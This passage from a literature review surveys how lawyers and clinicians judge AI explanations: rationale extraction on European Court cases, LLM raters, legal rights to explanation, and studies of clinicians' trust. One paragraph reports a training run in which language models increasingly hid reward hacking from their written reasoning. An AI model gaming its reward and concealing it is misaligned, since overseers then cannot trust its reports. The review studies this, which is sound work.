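| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| F1 from the passages alone | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Sets that Expert B found neither supportive nor sufficient | – | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

MaRC had the highest normalised scores of all the methods tested, including the seven that ISR draws on. This lead is partly due to its design, because MaRC searches for text with exactly the properties that the two scores measure. In another test, the researchers removed the words each method ranked highest and retrained the classifier. ISR did better than MaRC, but neither came first.

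### Why the passages failed

Expert B complained mainly that the passages were incomprehensible. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based", or a piece of a number followed by part of a date. Others stopped just before the words that made the legal point. Expert A had marked whole paragraphs or long uninterrupted stretches of text, which kept the events in order. This matters especially in fair-trial cases, where the violation often lies in the history of the proceedings.

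Showing more text would not have been enough to fix this, because MaRC already extracted more text than Expert A marked. Across the ten cases, MaRC extracted 168 passages with 5,183 tokens (words or parts of words), while Expert A marked 91 passages with 3,959 tokens.

The paper prints everything ISR extracted from one case, *Malayevy v. Russia*, a dispute over a flat. Fourteen of the 25 fragments run across a paragraph number, from the last word or two of one paragraph to the first few words of the next. Expert B described them as random words.

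Fragments like these have two possible explanations. The classifier may respond to dates and paragraph breaks, in which case the passages are faithful and the classifier is unsound, or ISR may have failed to find the text the classifier used. The second is quite likely, because ISR's sufficiency score is barely above that of random passages. MaRC's scores are better evidence that its passages influenced the classifier, though the reservation about how it chooses them still applies. Expert B judged only whether the passages make sense as legal reasons, so those verdicts can't show which explanation is right.

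The comparison with Expert A was also not entirely fair. In the paper's sample documents, the extracted passages are in lower case, with spaces around the punctuation and placeholders for unrecognised characters, while Expert A's passages keep their normal spelling and capitals. Expert B could probably tell which passages a person had chosen, and some of the difficulty in reading the others came from their formatting. Extending each fragment to a full sentence would have better shown whether the methods had found the right part of the case. The results section also describes Expert A's passages as far more sufficient but does not report how many of the ten sets passed, so it is hard to tell how strict Expert B was.

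An earlier round of the project suggests that the poor ratings weren't due to one harsh rater. Several legal experts rated individual passages from five other cases and decided each rating by majority vote. They found 13 of MaRC's 159 passages supportive and 8 of ISR's 170. Namazov and colleagues stopped having passages rated individually because a single passage conveyed so little about the outcome.

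Górski and Ramakrishna (2021), in *Explainable artificial intelligence, lawyer's perspective*, applied Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP to a classifier of legal texts and had legal professionals judge the accuracy of the explanations. They then asked the same people what qualities an AI system for legal decisions should have and what they understood by explainable AI, as a pilot for a larger survey. An "accurate" explanation could be one that is plausible to a lawyer or one that is faithful to the classifier. A good rating would be evidence only of plausibility, because lawyers can tell whether the highlighted words bear on the legal category but not whether the classifier relied on them.

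### Language models as substitutes for the expert

Expert evaluation is slow and expensive. The ten-case study cost thousands of euros, and in the earlier round each decision took an annotator about an hour. Namazov and colleagues therefore tested whether language models could replace Expert B. Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2 judged the same 30 sets of passages, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

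κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of cases on which two raters agree and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Llama did best, with 0.40 on sufficiency and 0.29 on support. Gemma scored −0.03 and −0.23, slightly worse than chance. Giving the models examples of Expert B's own verdicts raised Gemma's scores but lowered Llama's. With only 30 sets, the figures are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Llama's 0.40 runs from 0.05 to 0.71.

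The models sometimes agreed with each other much more than with the lawyer. In one version of the sufficiency task, Mixtral and Gemma reached a kappa of 0.87 with each other but only about 0.2 with Expert B. Anyone who took the models' consensus as a sign of quality would have been badly misled.

All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers left out proprietary ones so that others could reproduce the results. Current models might do much better, but researchers would still have to check them against lawyers' judgments. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) used GPT-4 to write the expert explanations that it used as a benchmark for plausibility. A method that does well on that benchmark produces explanations like GPT-4's, which may differ from a specialist's.

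### When experts choose different passages

Comparing the passages a model relied on with those an expert chose assumes that another expert would have chosen much the same ones. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, tested this with two specialists in international human rights law. The specialists read the facts of 40 cases, averaging 2,764 words per case. For each article that the applicant said had been violated, they predicted the outcome and highlighted the words that made that outcome more likely. There were 76 case-article pairs in total.

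The average kappa between the two specialists was 0.24. Only 13 of the 76 pairs scored above 0.4, and three scored below zero. People who mark supporting passages in other kinds of text agree much more. DeYoung and colleagues report averages between 0.62 and 0.85 for six datasets, including film reviews and fact-checking, although some of those figures compare each person with a majority vote that includes that person's own vote.

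Part of the disagreement came from how the researchers set the task. The specialists knew which articles were at issue, but not which was the main complaint or which of the many parts of Article 6 the applicant had invoked. Agreement averaged about 0.15 for Article 6 and 0.26 for other articles. It was lowest, at about 0.09, for subsidiary complaints that the Court's database left out and the researchers restored by hand. Agreement also tended to be lower when the statement of facts was longer. Better instructions might therefore increase agreement.

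The paper by Xu and colleagues is inconsistent about whether the specialists agreed more about passages when they predicted the same outcome or different ones. It reports more agreement when the predictions differed, with a kappa of about 0.34 against 0.22, and the specialists suggested that they might have picked the same facts and read them differently. But according to the paper's description of its coding, the higher figure belongs to pairs on which the specialists made the same prediction. If that description is right, the finding is that lawyers who expect the same outcome tend to point to the same facts, which is unsurprising.

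Xu and colleagues also compared six classifiers with the specialists. Kappa was about 0.12 with one specialist and 0.09 with the other. Classifiers given the text of the article as well as the facts predicted outcomes better, but their agreement with the specialists hardly changed. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models might predict outcomes correctly for the wrong reasons.

These scores are low, but the specialists' agreement with each other was only 0.24. A model can't reasonably be expected to match either specialist much more closely than the other specialist does, so 0.24 is a fairer target than 1. The models reached a little under half of it, which leaves a real gap, but a much smaller one than a target of 1 would imply.

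Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, treated the Court itself as the expert. They compared the scores from two explanation methods with the paragraphs of facts that judges cited in their rulings. The correlations ranged from 0.003 to 0.094 in absolute value, so the scores and citations were almost unrelated. The citations have the advantage of coming from the people who decided the case, but a program identified them by matching text patterns, and a fact can influence judges without being cited.

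Two lawyers' highlights can overlap very little even when the lawyers agree about the law. In a case with a ten-year delay and six needless adjournments, one lawyer might highlight the delay and another the adjournments. Each would probably accept the other's passage as a good reason, but a word-by-word comparison would count them as disagreeing completely. Xu and colleagues point out that the reverse also happens, when two people highlight the same sentence for different reasons.

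Asking an expert to judge finished sets of passages, as Namazov and colleagues did, is a better test of plausibility than counting shared words because it allows for several good answers. With more lawyers, researchers could measure how often lawyers accept each other's passages and use that rate as the standard for a model.

### Reasons written by language models

Highlighted text leaves the reader to work out how the facts lead to the outcome. A language model can write out that argument, and lawyers rate these written explanations much more highly. In *Vichara*, Nair and Anish (2026) describe a system that predicts whether an Indian court allowed or dismissed an appeal and explains the prediction under headings familiar to lawyers: facts, issues, law, reasoning and conclusion. Three practising advocates with seven to eight years' experience rated 25 explanations from each of four language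 models from 1 to 5. They saw the case document and the predicted outcome with each explanation.

| Model | Clarity | Linking | Usefulness | F1 for predictions (larger dataset) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 | 81.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 | 69.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 72.1 |

"Linking" is how well the explanation connects the facts to the predicted outcome. The advocates agreed well with one another, with multi-rater kappas between 0.63 and 0.70. This doesn't contradict the low agreement between the specialists in Xu and colleagues' study, because the advocates rated finished explanations on a defined scale, while the specialists had to choose passages from a long text.

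GPT-4o mini came first on every measure, but the ratings of the other models didn't follow their predictive accuracy. Mistral had the second-highest-rated explanations but was the worst predictor of the four on both datasets. An advocate who judged these systems by their explanations would have preferred Mistral to Llama, although Llama was nearly eight points better at predicting outcomes.

On this rating scale, an explanation can earn full marks for linking by making a strong case for a wrong prediction, because the criterion concerns the predicted outcome, not the actual one. High marks are easier to get because Vichara predicts the outcome first, then gives it to the language model with instructions to write the explanation. Language models are trained on large amounts of argumentative writing and can usually produce a coherent argument for a given conclusion. A lawyer can check that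 argument against the case and the law, but not against the computation that produced the prediction. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people found explanations from deceptive systems as convincing as those from truthful ones.

The reasoning a model writes before its answer may also be incomplete. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety document for Gemini 4 Argon on a small training run that was not part of any production model. In that run, the share of reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) that went unmentioned in the written reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

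Nair and Anish did not test whether Vichara's explanations were faithful, and the system's design gives some reason to doubt that they were. The system reads a document that includes the court's own ruling, summarises that ruling, and predicts that the appeal succeeded if the summary shows that the court granted any of what the appellant wanted. A faithful explanation could therefore be as short as "the court granted the request." The advocates instead rated a full legal argument about facts, statutes and precedents, most of which explains why the court might have decided as it did.

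## What lawyers and clinicians understand and find useful

An expert can understand an explanation and still have no use for it. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about a prototype that uses seven blood values to estimate how likely a heart-failure patient is to deteriorate soon. One explanation was a short rule that the model rates the risk as high when two of the values are beyond certain limits. An internist understood the rule but dismissed it, saying "I already knew that".

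Another explanation showed how the estimate would fall if some values were different. One of these values was NT-proBNP, a substance that the heart releases under strain. The internist objected that physicians can't influence NT-proBNP directly. They treat the heart, and the level then falls.

Understandability is whether the expert grasps what an explanation means. The internist's complaint about the rule was about relevance, meaning whether the rule added anything that mattered to the case. The complaint about NT-proBNP was about actionability, meaning whether the expert could do anything with the information. Clinicians usually act on information by examining, testing or treating a patient, and lawyers by challenging or defending a decision.

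### Legal experts and a refused loan

For the Explanation Dialogues, a study of explanations for a bank loan decision, State and colleagues contacted about thirty experts on data protection law and automated decisions, and obtained nine questionnaires and six interviews. The questionnaire asked participants to imagine they were the in-house legal adviser of a bank whose model had refused a customer's loan application. The bank was going to give the customer an explanation, so the experts had to consider whether a lay person would understand it, as well as whether they understood it themselves.

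Each participant saw an overview of the model and three of these four displays:

| Display | What it showed | Participants who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | A chart of how much each input matters across all applicants | 9 |
| Local SHAP | Charts of how much each input contributed to this customer's result | 8 |
| DiCE | A table with two altered applications that the model would have approved | 6 |
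| LORE | A rule that led to the refusal, and a rule that would have led to approval | 4 |

The experts found the displays hard to understand and lacking in information. Global SHAP did worst because it contained nothing about the customer. One expert suspected the chart was misleading about whether moving money from a savings account to a current account would help. Opinions of local SHAP ranged from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me". DiCE made the role of individual inputs clearer, but participants wanted to know what a counterfactual was and how the method had chosen the two it showed. Opinions were most divided on LORE, and none of its four readers could tell how any change other than the one suggested would affect the result.

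One expert thought that customers could contest the refusal even if they didn't understand the local SHAP charts, because they would know where to inquire further. The DiCE table let customers check whether the bank had entered their data correctly, and it suggested what to improve before reapplying. One participant thought the table would please customers but found it no help in assessing the risk of discrimination. A small majority of participants considered DiCE suitable for contesting a decision, but most considered it inadequate for checking that the decision was lawful and fair.

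Suppose a SHAP chart attributes most of a bank's refusal to a late payment. The customer can then object that the payment was on time. But the chart doesn't show whether the bank was allowed to count the payment, or why one late payment should outweigh ten years of on-time ones. Two interviewees argued strongly that an explanation should include this kind of justification. One comment was that such displays mostly lack the arguments a person would want to make.

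State and colleagues could not say that any of the displays complied with data protection law. They concluded that whether experts saw an explanation as compliant depended closely on how well it let people exercise their rights, especially the right to contest. This finding partly reflects the study's design, because the researchers started from the premise that a decision must be understandable to be contestable, and the questionnaire asked directly whether each display would let a customer contest the refusal. They acknowledge that some of their questions were leading. One lawyer dissented in the interviews and cared mainly about having an efficient procedure, whether or not anyone could understand the rules.

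Every participant assessed the displays twice, once for a customer the model had correctly classed as high-risk and once for one it had classed wrongly. Their answers hardly differed between the two cases. One expert explained that the model's workings mattered, not its result. That is a reasonable view of what a bank should disclose, but it is not evidence that the displays made a mistaken refusal easier to challenge than a correct one.

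Most participants were academics whom the researchers found through their own professional networks. The researchers also told them to assume the bank's explanations were truthful, which a lawyer acting for a real customer would have no reason to do. This instruction may explain why hardly anyone who filled in the questionnaire saw a conflict between the bank's interests and the customer's.

### Rights to an explanation in European law

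Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions if a contract requires them, the person explicitly consents, or the law authorises them. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The Regulation mentions a right to obtain an explanation only in Recital 71, part of its non-binding preamble, and lawyers argued for years about whether the right existed.

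The Court of Justice of the EU largely settled the matter in February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court based its decision on another part of the GDPR, the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The explanation must let the customer understand and challenge the decision. It must describe the procedure and principles the company actually applied, so that the customer can see which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

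The right also applies to some scores that another company acts on. The law firm Arthur Cox's commentary *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* connects the ruling to the earlier SCHUFA judgment. Under that judgment, a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into or ending a contract.

The judgment supports the legal experts' link between explaining a decision and contesting it. It is also more favourable to counterfactuals than some of them were, since the Court said it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Because the explanation must describe what the company actually applied, it has to be faithful as well as clear. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) had already compared explanation methods with the requirements of several fields of European law in *How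 Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* They concluded that current methods do not fully meet these requirements, particularly on faithfulness, which SHAP and LIME, for example, do not guarantee.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right belongs to anyone whom the decision significantly affects and who considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it is not limited to decisions that software makes alone. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms.

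It is less clear when people can use this right. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. An amendment in July 2026 postponed much of the regime for high-risk systems, but according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the postponed part is Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to be in force. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part, and for credit scoring they do not apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, a bank could argue that its credit-scoring system is not yet classified as high-risk, so the right does not cover it. The customer can still rely on the GDPR, which the AI Act leaves in place.

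Patients get less from Article 86 because it covers only the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency triage but not medical devices in general. Medical devices come under Annex I, and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* gives August 2028 as their compliance deadline. The Act's main requirement for them is that the organisation using a high-risk system should be able to interpret its output. The law therefore mostly provides for explaining a loan decision to the person affected, and for helping the professional who uses the software in a hospital.

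### Clinicians' preferences

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, five in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine, to rate explanations for predictions about COVID-19 patients. The models used symptoms, medical history, laboratory results and features of a chest X-ray to predict whether a patient needed to be in hospital or could recover at home. Each clinician assessed ten real patients and, for each one, saw SHAP scores, a small decision tree produced by a method called AraucanaXAI, and a Bayesian network, which is a readable model of how the patient's characteristics and the outcome depend on one another. They rated on a six-point scale whether each explanation was intuitively understandable and whether it helped them take a proper decision.

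The clinicians rated SHAP highest on both questions and the Bayesian network lowest. The two ratings tended to rise together, with correlations above 0.45 in most groups. This could mean that clinicians have to understand an explanation before they can act on it, or that they gave a display they liked good marks for everything. For the decision tree, the correlation was only 0.17 among the emergency physicians and 0.27 among the less experienced clinicians, too weak to distinguish from chance.

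Preferences varied by specialty. The infectious disease specialists chose SHAP as the most suitable explanation in 72% of their assessments, while the emergency physicians chose it in 44% and the decision tree in 36%. One emergency physician, who talked through the questionnaire aloud, said the tree resembled the flowcharts emergency physicians follow in their heads. Two clinicians independently rated the explanations for each patient, and no pair reached even moderate agreement on any method.

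The heart-failure study by Haas and colleagues helps explain such preferences. Its participants were twelve cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and the internist. Each saw the same patient with three explanations of the same risk estimate: a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactual scenarios, and a two-value rule from a method called Anchors. The interviewers briefly explained how to read each one.

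| | SHAP chart | Counterfactual table | Anchors rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked first by | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Average rank | 1.26 | 2.20 | 2.53 |
| Called it complete / incomplete | 10 / 5 | 8 / 5 | 5 / 10 |
| Positive / negative about acting on it | 12 / 3 | 9 / 5 | 10 / 3 |
| Positive / negative about its usefulness | 10 / 4 | 10 / 5 | 11 / 2 |

The participants liked the chart because the bars and colours showed the important values at a glance. Some also wanted the normal range for each blood value, and some wanted to see how the values had changed over time. One cardiologist said that a risk of 83% meant little on its own, but that a tenfold rise would be a reason to call the patient immediately.

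Participants had more trouble with the counterfactual table. Six first read its three scenarios as measurements taken at different times. Once they understood it, some valued seeing how much each change would affect the risk. Others found the scenarios medically useless or dangerous. One cardiologist said that a sodium level in the table would be incompatible with life, and worried that a scenario with higher haemoglobin might prompt someone to give a blood transfusion, which would be the wrong treatment.

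These objections come from a general limit of counterfactuals. The table shows how the model's estimate would change if a number in its input were different, not what would happen to a patient if a physician changed that number. NT-proBNP helps the model predict deterioration because it reflects the state of the heart. A treatment that lowered the reading without helping the heart would improve the estimate but leave the patient just as ill.

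Ten participants complained that the Anchors rule was too simple or told them nothing new. They preferred the chart, yet more of them were positive about the rule's usefulness than about the chart's, and fewer were negative. They could imagine the rule in a discharge letter or as a quick guide for a doctor from another specialty. An explanation's relevance depends on who reads it, since a general practitioner may not know what is obvious to a cardiologist.

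The study can't separate the effect of each method from the effect of its presentation. Participants saw SHAP as a coloured chart, the counterfactuals as a table full of digits and Anchors as a few lines of text, so some of SHAP's lead may have been a preference for charts. Each participant also saw only one example of each method. Eight of the 15 participants wanted more than one type of explanation, and a common suggestion was to show the chart first and the counterfactuals on request.

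### When explanations disagree

Combining explanation methods creates a problem if they give different reasons for the same output, which can happen even when both work as intended. Suppose a model puts a patient's baseline risk of deteriorating at 0.10. A fast heart rate or fast breathing raises it by 0.80, but having both adds nothing more. A fever always adds 0.05, so a patient with all three signs has a risk of 0.95.

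One explanation method removes each sign in turn and records how much the predicted risk falls. SHAP instead averages each sign's contribution over every order in which the signs could be added.

| Sign | Fall in risk when removed | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|
| Fast heart rate | 0 | 0.40 |
| Fast breathing | 0 | 0.40 |
| Fever | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first method ranks fever as the most important sign, because either of the other two can keep the risk high when the other is absent. SHAP ranks fever last. Both sets of numbers describe the model correctly, but they measure different things, and a nurse who saw only the rankings could not tell that. In practice, methods also disagree because some rely on samples and approximations that can be wrong. Fresz and colleagues say that agreement between methods can be a sign that they are faithful, but there is no established way to resolve a disagreement.

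Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, tested how clinicians react to such disagreements. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units for 45 to 60 minutes each. They showed them a prototype that warns up to eight hours in advance that a patient's condition may trigger the hospital's early warning score. For each of two patients, the prototype displayed the three main factors behind the alert according to each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the first method ranked the vital sign that had set off the alarm highest, and the second did not list it. For the other patient, both methods listed the sign that had set off the alarm but ranked it differently.

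The disagreement did not worry the clinicians much as long as the alert was accurate. They would examine the patient in any case, and three of them pointed out that different explanations could lead to the same clinical decision. A senior doctor compared this with ordinary medicine, where separate pieces of evidence often support one conclusion. But the same doctor said that information that seemed out of context was enough to make a clinician less certain. Some factors were clear but not worth showing. One nurse said that length of stay added little because staff already know that patients who stay longer are at higher risk, whereas changes in vital signs did help. Another wanted the system to suggest a likely cause, such as sepsis, instead of just reporting a high temperature or heart rate.

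The researchers deliberately chose correct alerts, so their study can't show how clinicians would react to conflicting explanations of a false alarm. When an alert appears on a real ward, nobody yet knows whether it is right. Clinicians may know how often the system has been right, but for the patient in front of them, an odd explanation could be one of the few warnings that the alert is wrong. If they are used to ignoring disagreements between explanations, they might miss it.

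An intensive care nurse who doubts an explanation can check the patient, but a refused loan applicant can't do anything similar, because the decision has already been made and the explanation may be the main thing they can challenge. If one explanation method attributes the refusal to a late payment and another to a short employment history, the applicant doesn't know which to dispute. A bank that could choose between the methods could pick the explanation that was hardest to contest.

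### Justifications and traces

The legal experts' request for justifications and the nurse's request for a likely cause resemble a finding from the era of rule-based systems. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, had twenty practising auditors evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system. The system offered three types of explanation:

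- A trace lists the steps that led to the conclusion.
- A justification gives the reasons why a step is sound.
- A strategy describes the system's overall plan for solving the problem.

Suppose the system concludes that a company has set aside too little money for unpaid bills. A trace would show that overdue bills had risen but the reserve had not, and that a rule connected these facts to the conclusion. A justification would add that customers are less likely to pay older bills, so the reserve should grow as bills age. A strategy would explain why the system examined unpaid bills before other accounts.

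Ye and Johnson found that explanations made auditors more willing to accept the system's conclusions, and that justifications changed their views the most. The study measured how persuasive the explanations were, but not whether the auditors were right to accept the conclusions. It makes sense that justifications had the most effect on experts, because an auditor can check a reason against professional knowledge, while a list of steps only shows that the program followed its rules.

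None of the four recent studies repeats this comparison, because the methods they tested produce neither traces nor justifications. A SHAP chart, for example, doesn't show the steps the model took or why an input should matter. Clinicians who preferred the chart chose it over a table, a rule, a tree or a network, and nobody offered them a medical argument. Their comments were mixed. A cardiologist who found the Anchors rule too narrow wanted to understand the algorithm and how it reached its conclusion, which is closer to a request for a trace. Emergency physicians liked a decision tree that they could follow step by step.

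"Justification" also meant something different to the lawyers. An auditor or a physician wants to know why the conclusion follows from the facts, and statistics about borrowers who pay late might be a good answer. The lawyers in the loan study also wanted to know that the decision complied with the law. Information about the model can't show this, because it depends on legal rules that the model does not contain, so someone at the bank has to explain that part.

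The older preference for justifications therefore still seems to hold among lawyers, though the direct evidence comes from two of six interviews. Whether it holds among clinicians remains an open question. Researchers could repeat Ye and Johnson's comparison using justifications written by language models, as long as they included some wrong outputs.

### Differences between the professions and between their tasks

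Lawyers and clinicians both wanted information about the particular case instead of the model in general, and both found that even a display meant to be simple needed instructions. People in both groups suggested a short explanation with more detail on request.

The legal experts and cardiologists seemed to differ about format, probably more because of the reader and the available time than because of their training. The legal experts often asked for plain text to accompany or replace the charts. They were judging what a bank should send to a customer, who has time to read a letter and may need to quote from it. The cardiologists were imagining a busy clinic and praised the chart for being quicker than text, but they also saw a use for a few lines of text when they thought about writing to a general practitioner.

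The same applies to counterfactuals. In the loan case, the model's output determines the decision, so a customer who corrects a wrong income figure may get the loan. In the heart-failure case, the output estimates what happens in the patient's body, and changing an input does not change the body. Whether experts find counterfactuals useful therefore presumably depends more on the task than on their profession. A lawyer advising a hospital would probably raise the same objection as the cardiologists.

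Training and experience do seem to matter within a profession. The infectious disease specialists and emergency physicians in Pavia rated the same types of explanation but had different preferences. Some of the Australian participants expected junior staff to need explanations more than senior staff, and expected senior staff to consult explanations mainly when the system contradicted their judgment. But the effects of training and experience are hard to separate from the effects of the work, because emergency physicians decide faster than infectious disease specialists and senior staff handle different problems from junior staff. To separate them, researchers would have to give lawyers and clinicians the same explanation for the same purpose, which none of these studies did.

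### How much stated preferences can show

A sceptic could object that these findings are only opinions, and that experts may prefer explanations that do them no good. The study in Pavia gives some support to this view. Bergomi and colleagues chose the patients so that half of the predictions were wrong, and told the clinicians that some were. The clinicians still agreed with 86 of the 100 predictions they assessed. Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they also accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. They did so after reading explanations that they often rated as helpful for making a proper decision.

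This result does not prove that the explanations misled the clinicians. The researchers did not ask for a decision before showing the explanations, so the 86% has no baseline. The wrong predictions also seem to have been for harder patients. And a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, which was not necessarily best for the patient. But the result does show that a high actionability rating, which records only that the clinician felt helped, is not evidence of a better decision.

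Experts' complaints about explanations are better evidence than their praise. Six of 15 professionals misread a table of alternative scenarios as a series of measurements, so the table has a fault, whether or not it would have affected their decisions. Developers can fix the labels and exclude scenarios with impossible sodium levels without first running a trial. Dislike can also make an explanation less useful in practice. The two clinicians in Pavia who talked through their answers often skipped the Bayesian network because they found it hard to understand, and when they did, they missed any useful information it may have contained about the patient.

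## Trust and confidence

An explanation that experts find helpful may also make them trust the system more or feel more confident in their own decisions. In many studies, participants rate their trust, their confidence or both, and researchers treat a higher rating as a success. But more trust is good only if the system is trustworthy, and participants usually have little way of knowing whether it is.

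### What the ratings measure

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines trust in a model as believing that it can do a particular job and accepting the risk of being worse off if it fails. A dermatologist might trust software to tell melanomas from moles, for example, but not to identify a rash. Her confidence is how sure she is that her own final diagnosis is right. She can trust the software and still lose confidence, for instance when it contradicts her.

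Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that the trust would change if the system became better or worse. If a dermatologist trusts a system only because a colleague is enthusiastic about it, her trust is unwarranted, because it would survive a serious fault. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. The dermatologist's system may happen to be as good as she assumes.

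Questionnaires measure trust and confidence directly, usually by asking for a rating from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. Some studies combine several questions about trust into a scale and check that the answers are consistent with each other. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), for example, reports values between 0.84 and 0.88 for Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency with a maximum of 1. Consistent answers suggest that the questions measure the same attitude, but they don't show that the attitude is warranted, because a person could give equally consistent answers about a system that is right 95% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time.

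To find out whether trust is warranted, researchers have to compare it with how good the system is. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), they typically vary the system's trustworthiness and measure how much people rely on it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) instead compared lay users' trust ratings with six objective indicators. Ratings given during the task consistently matched only one indicator, the accuracy users had experienced, and according to the paper, even this match may well have been due to chance.

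### Italian judges and a rent reduction

*Artificial Intelligence and Renegotiation of Commercial Lease Contracts Affected by Pandemic-Related Contingencies* (Parton, D'Ovidio and colleagues, 2022) describes A.I.A.Co., a prototype that suggests how much a court should reduce a business tenant's rent because of the Covid-19 lockdowns. The team generated 600 fictional cases, asked 30 Italian judges to decide them, and trained a model on the judges' 557 answers.

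They then surveyed 138 people with legal backgrounds, including judges, lawyers, legal scholars and students. Participants read a fictional case with the model's suggested reduction and rated how far they agreed with it from 1 to 5. After seeing the three features that mattered most according to SHAP, such as the share of income the tenant had lost, they rated their confidence in the suggestion on the same scale. The rating that Parton and colleagues call "confidence" measures trust in the system, because it is about the model's output.

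The judges' confidence rose markedly after they saw the explanation, but confidence hardly changed in some of the other groups. The judges also gave the highest ratings on every other question. For example, they rated the usefulness of counterfactuals at 4.25, compared with 3.72 for all participants and 3.50 for law students.

The written results include neither the number of judges nor a significance test. Judges, lawyers and scholars together made up 67.7% of participants, or about 93 of 138 people. The judges' average ratings of 4.25 and 4.37 could come from a group of only eight (34/8 = 4.25 and 35/8 = 4.375) or from a much larger one. If there were eight judges, the average would rise by half a point if four of them gave ratings one point higher. The difference between judges and other lawyers might therefore come from four people's ratings, and a larger study is needed to establish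 whether the two groups differ.

The judges were also more positive about things unrelated to the explanation, such as the presentation of the case, which they rated at 4.37, compared with 3.62 for all participants. Some of the rise could therefore reflect goodwill towards the project. Everyone also rated the same suggestion twice, with no comparison group, so a second look at the case might have raised confidence even without SHAP.

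The survey also couldn't show whether the judges' trust was warranted. The model's suggestions differed from the reductions that judges had chosen by about 11 percentage points on average, which is a large error given that its average suggestion was a reduction of about 18%. As in the welfare-benefit experiment, a list of the most important features wouldn't reveal such an error.

### Ten studies of clinicians' trust

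Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, screened 778 articles and found only ten that measured how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five of these studies and had no effect in three. In the other two, they could increase or decrease trust, depending on the explanation.

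The five positive results vary in the strength of their evidence. In one study, pathologists judged for themselves whether explanations had increased their trust; about 70% agreed and about 10% disagreed. The largest, a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, found that those who considered an AI system's results more explainable were more inclined to trust it, but physicians who like AI in general might hold both opinions. A third study did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust.

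The studies that found no effect vary just as much in size, as one had 223 participants and another had two. In the larger one, physicians saw chest X-rays with or without annotations explaining the advice they were given. The annotations did not meaningfully change the physicians' confidence in their final diagnoses, but non-radiologists diagnosed more accurately with them, a benefit that measuring confidence alone would have missed.

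One of the two studies with varied results is more worrying. Its 41 practitioners were more inclined to accept a chemotherapy recommendation that came with an explanation, but the explanations didn't help them identify incorrect recommendations. In earlier interviews by the same researchers, some clinicians skipped the explanations, while others looked at them only to confirm what they already thought.

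Rosenbacke and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten studies. They also note that none of the studies tried to establish how much trust was warranted.

### Trust in a melanoma classifier

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists or dermatologists in training. Each diagnosed 15 images of melanomas and moles, one of them a repeat. They worked alone in the first round, saw the software's diagnosis in the second, and also saw its reasons in the third. For each reason, the software named a characteristic, such as black dots at the edge of the spot, outlined it on the image, and labelled the evidence for it as strong or weak. The rounds were at least two weeks apart, and the researchers didn't tell the clinicians that each round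 used the same images.

In the second and third rounds, the clinicians rated their trust in the software's decision and their confidence in their own diagnosis from 1 to 10. The average ratings below combine the figures that Chanda and colleagues report separately for certain and uncertain predictions.

| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the software's decision | 6.72 | 6.95 |
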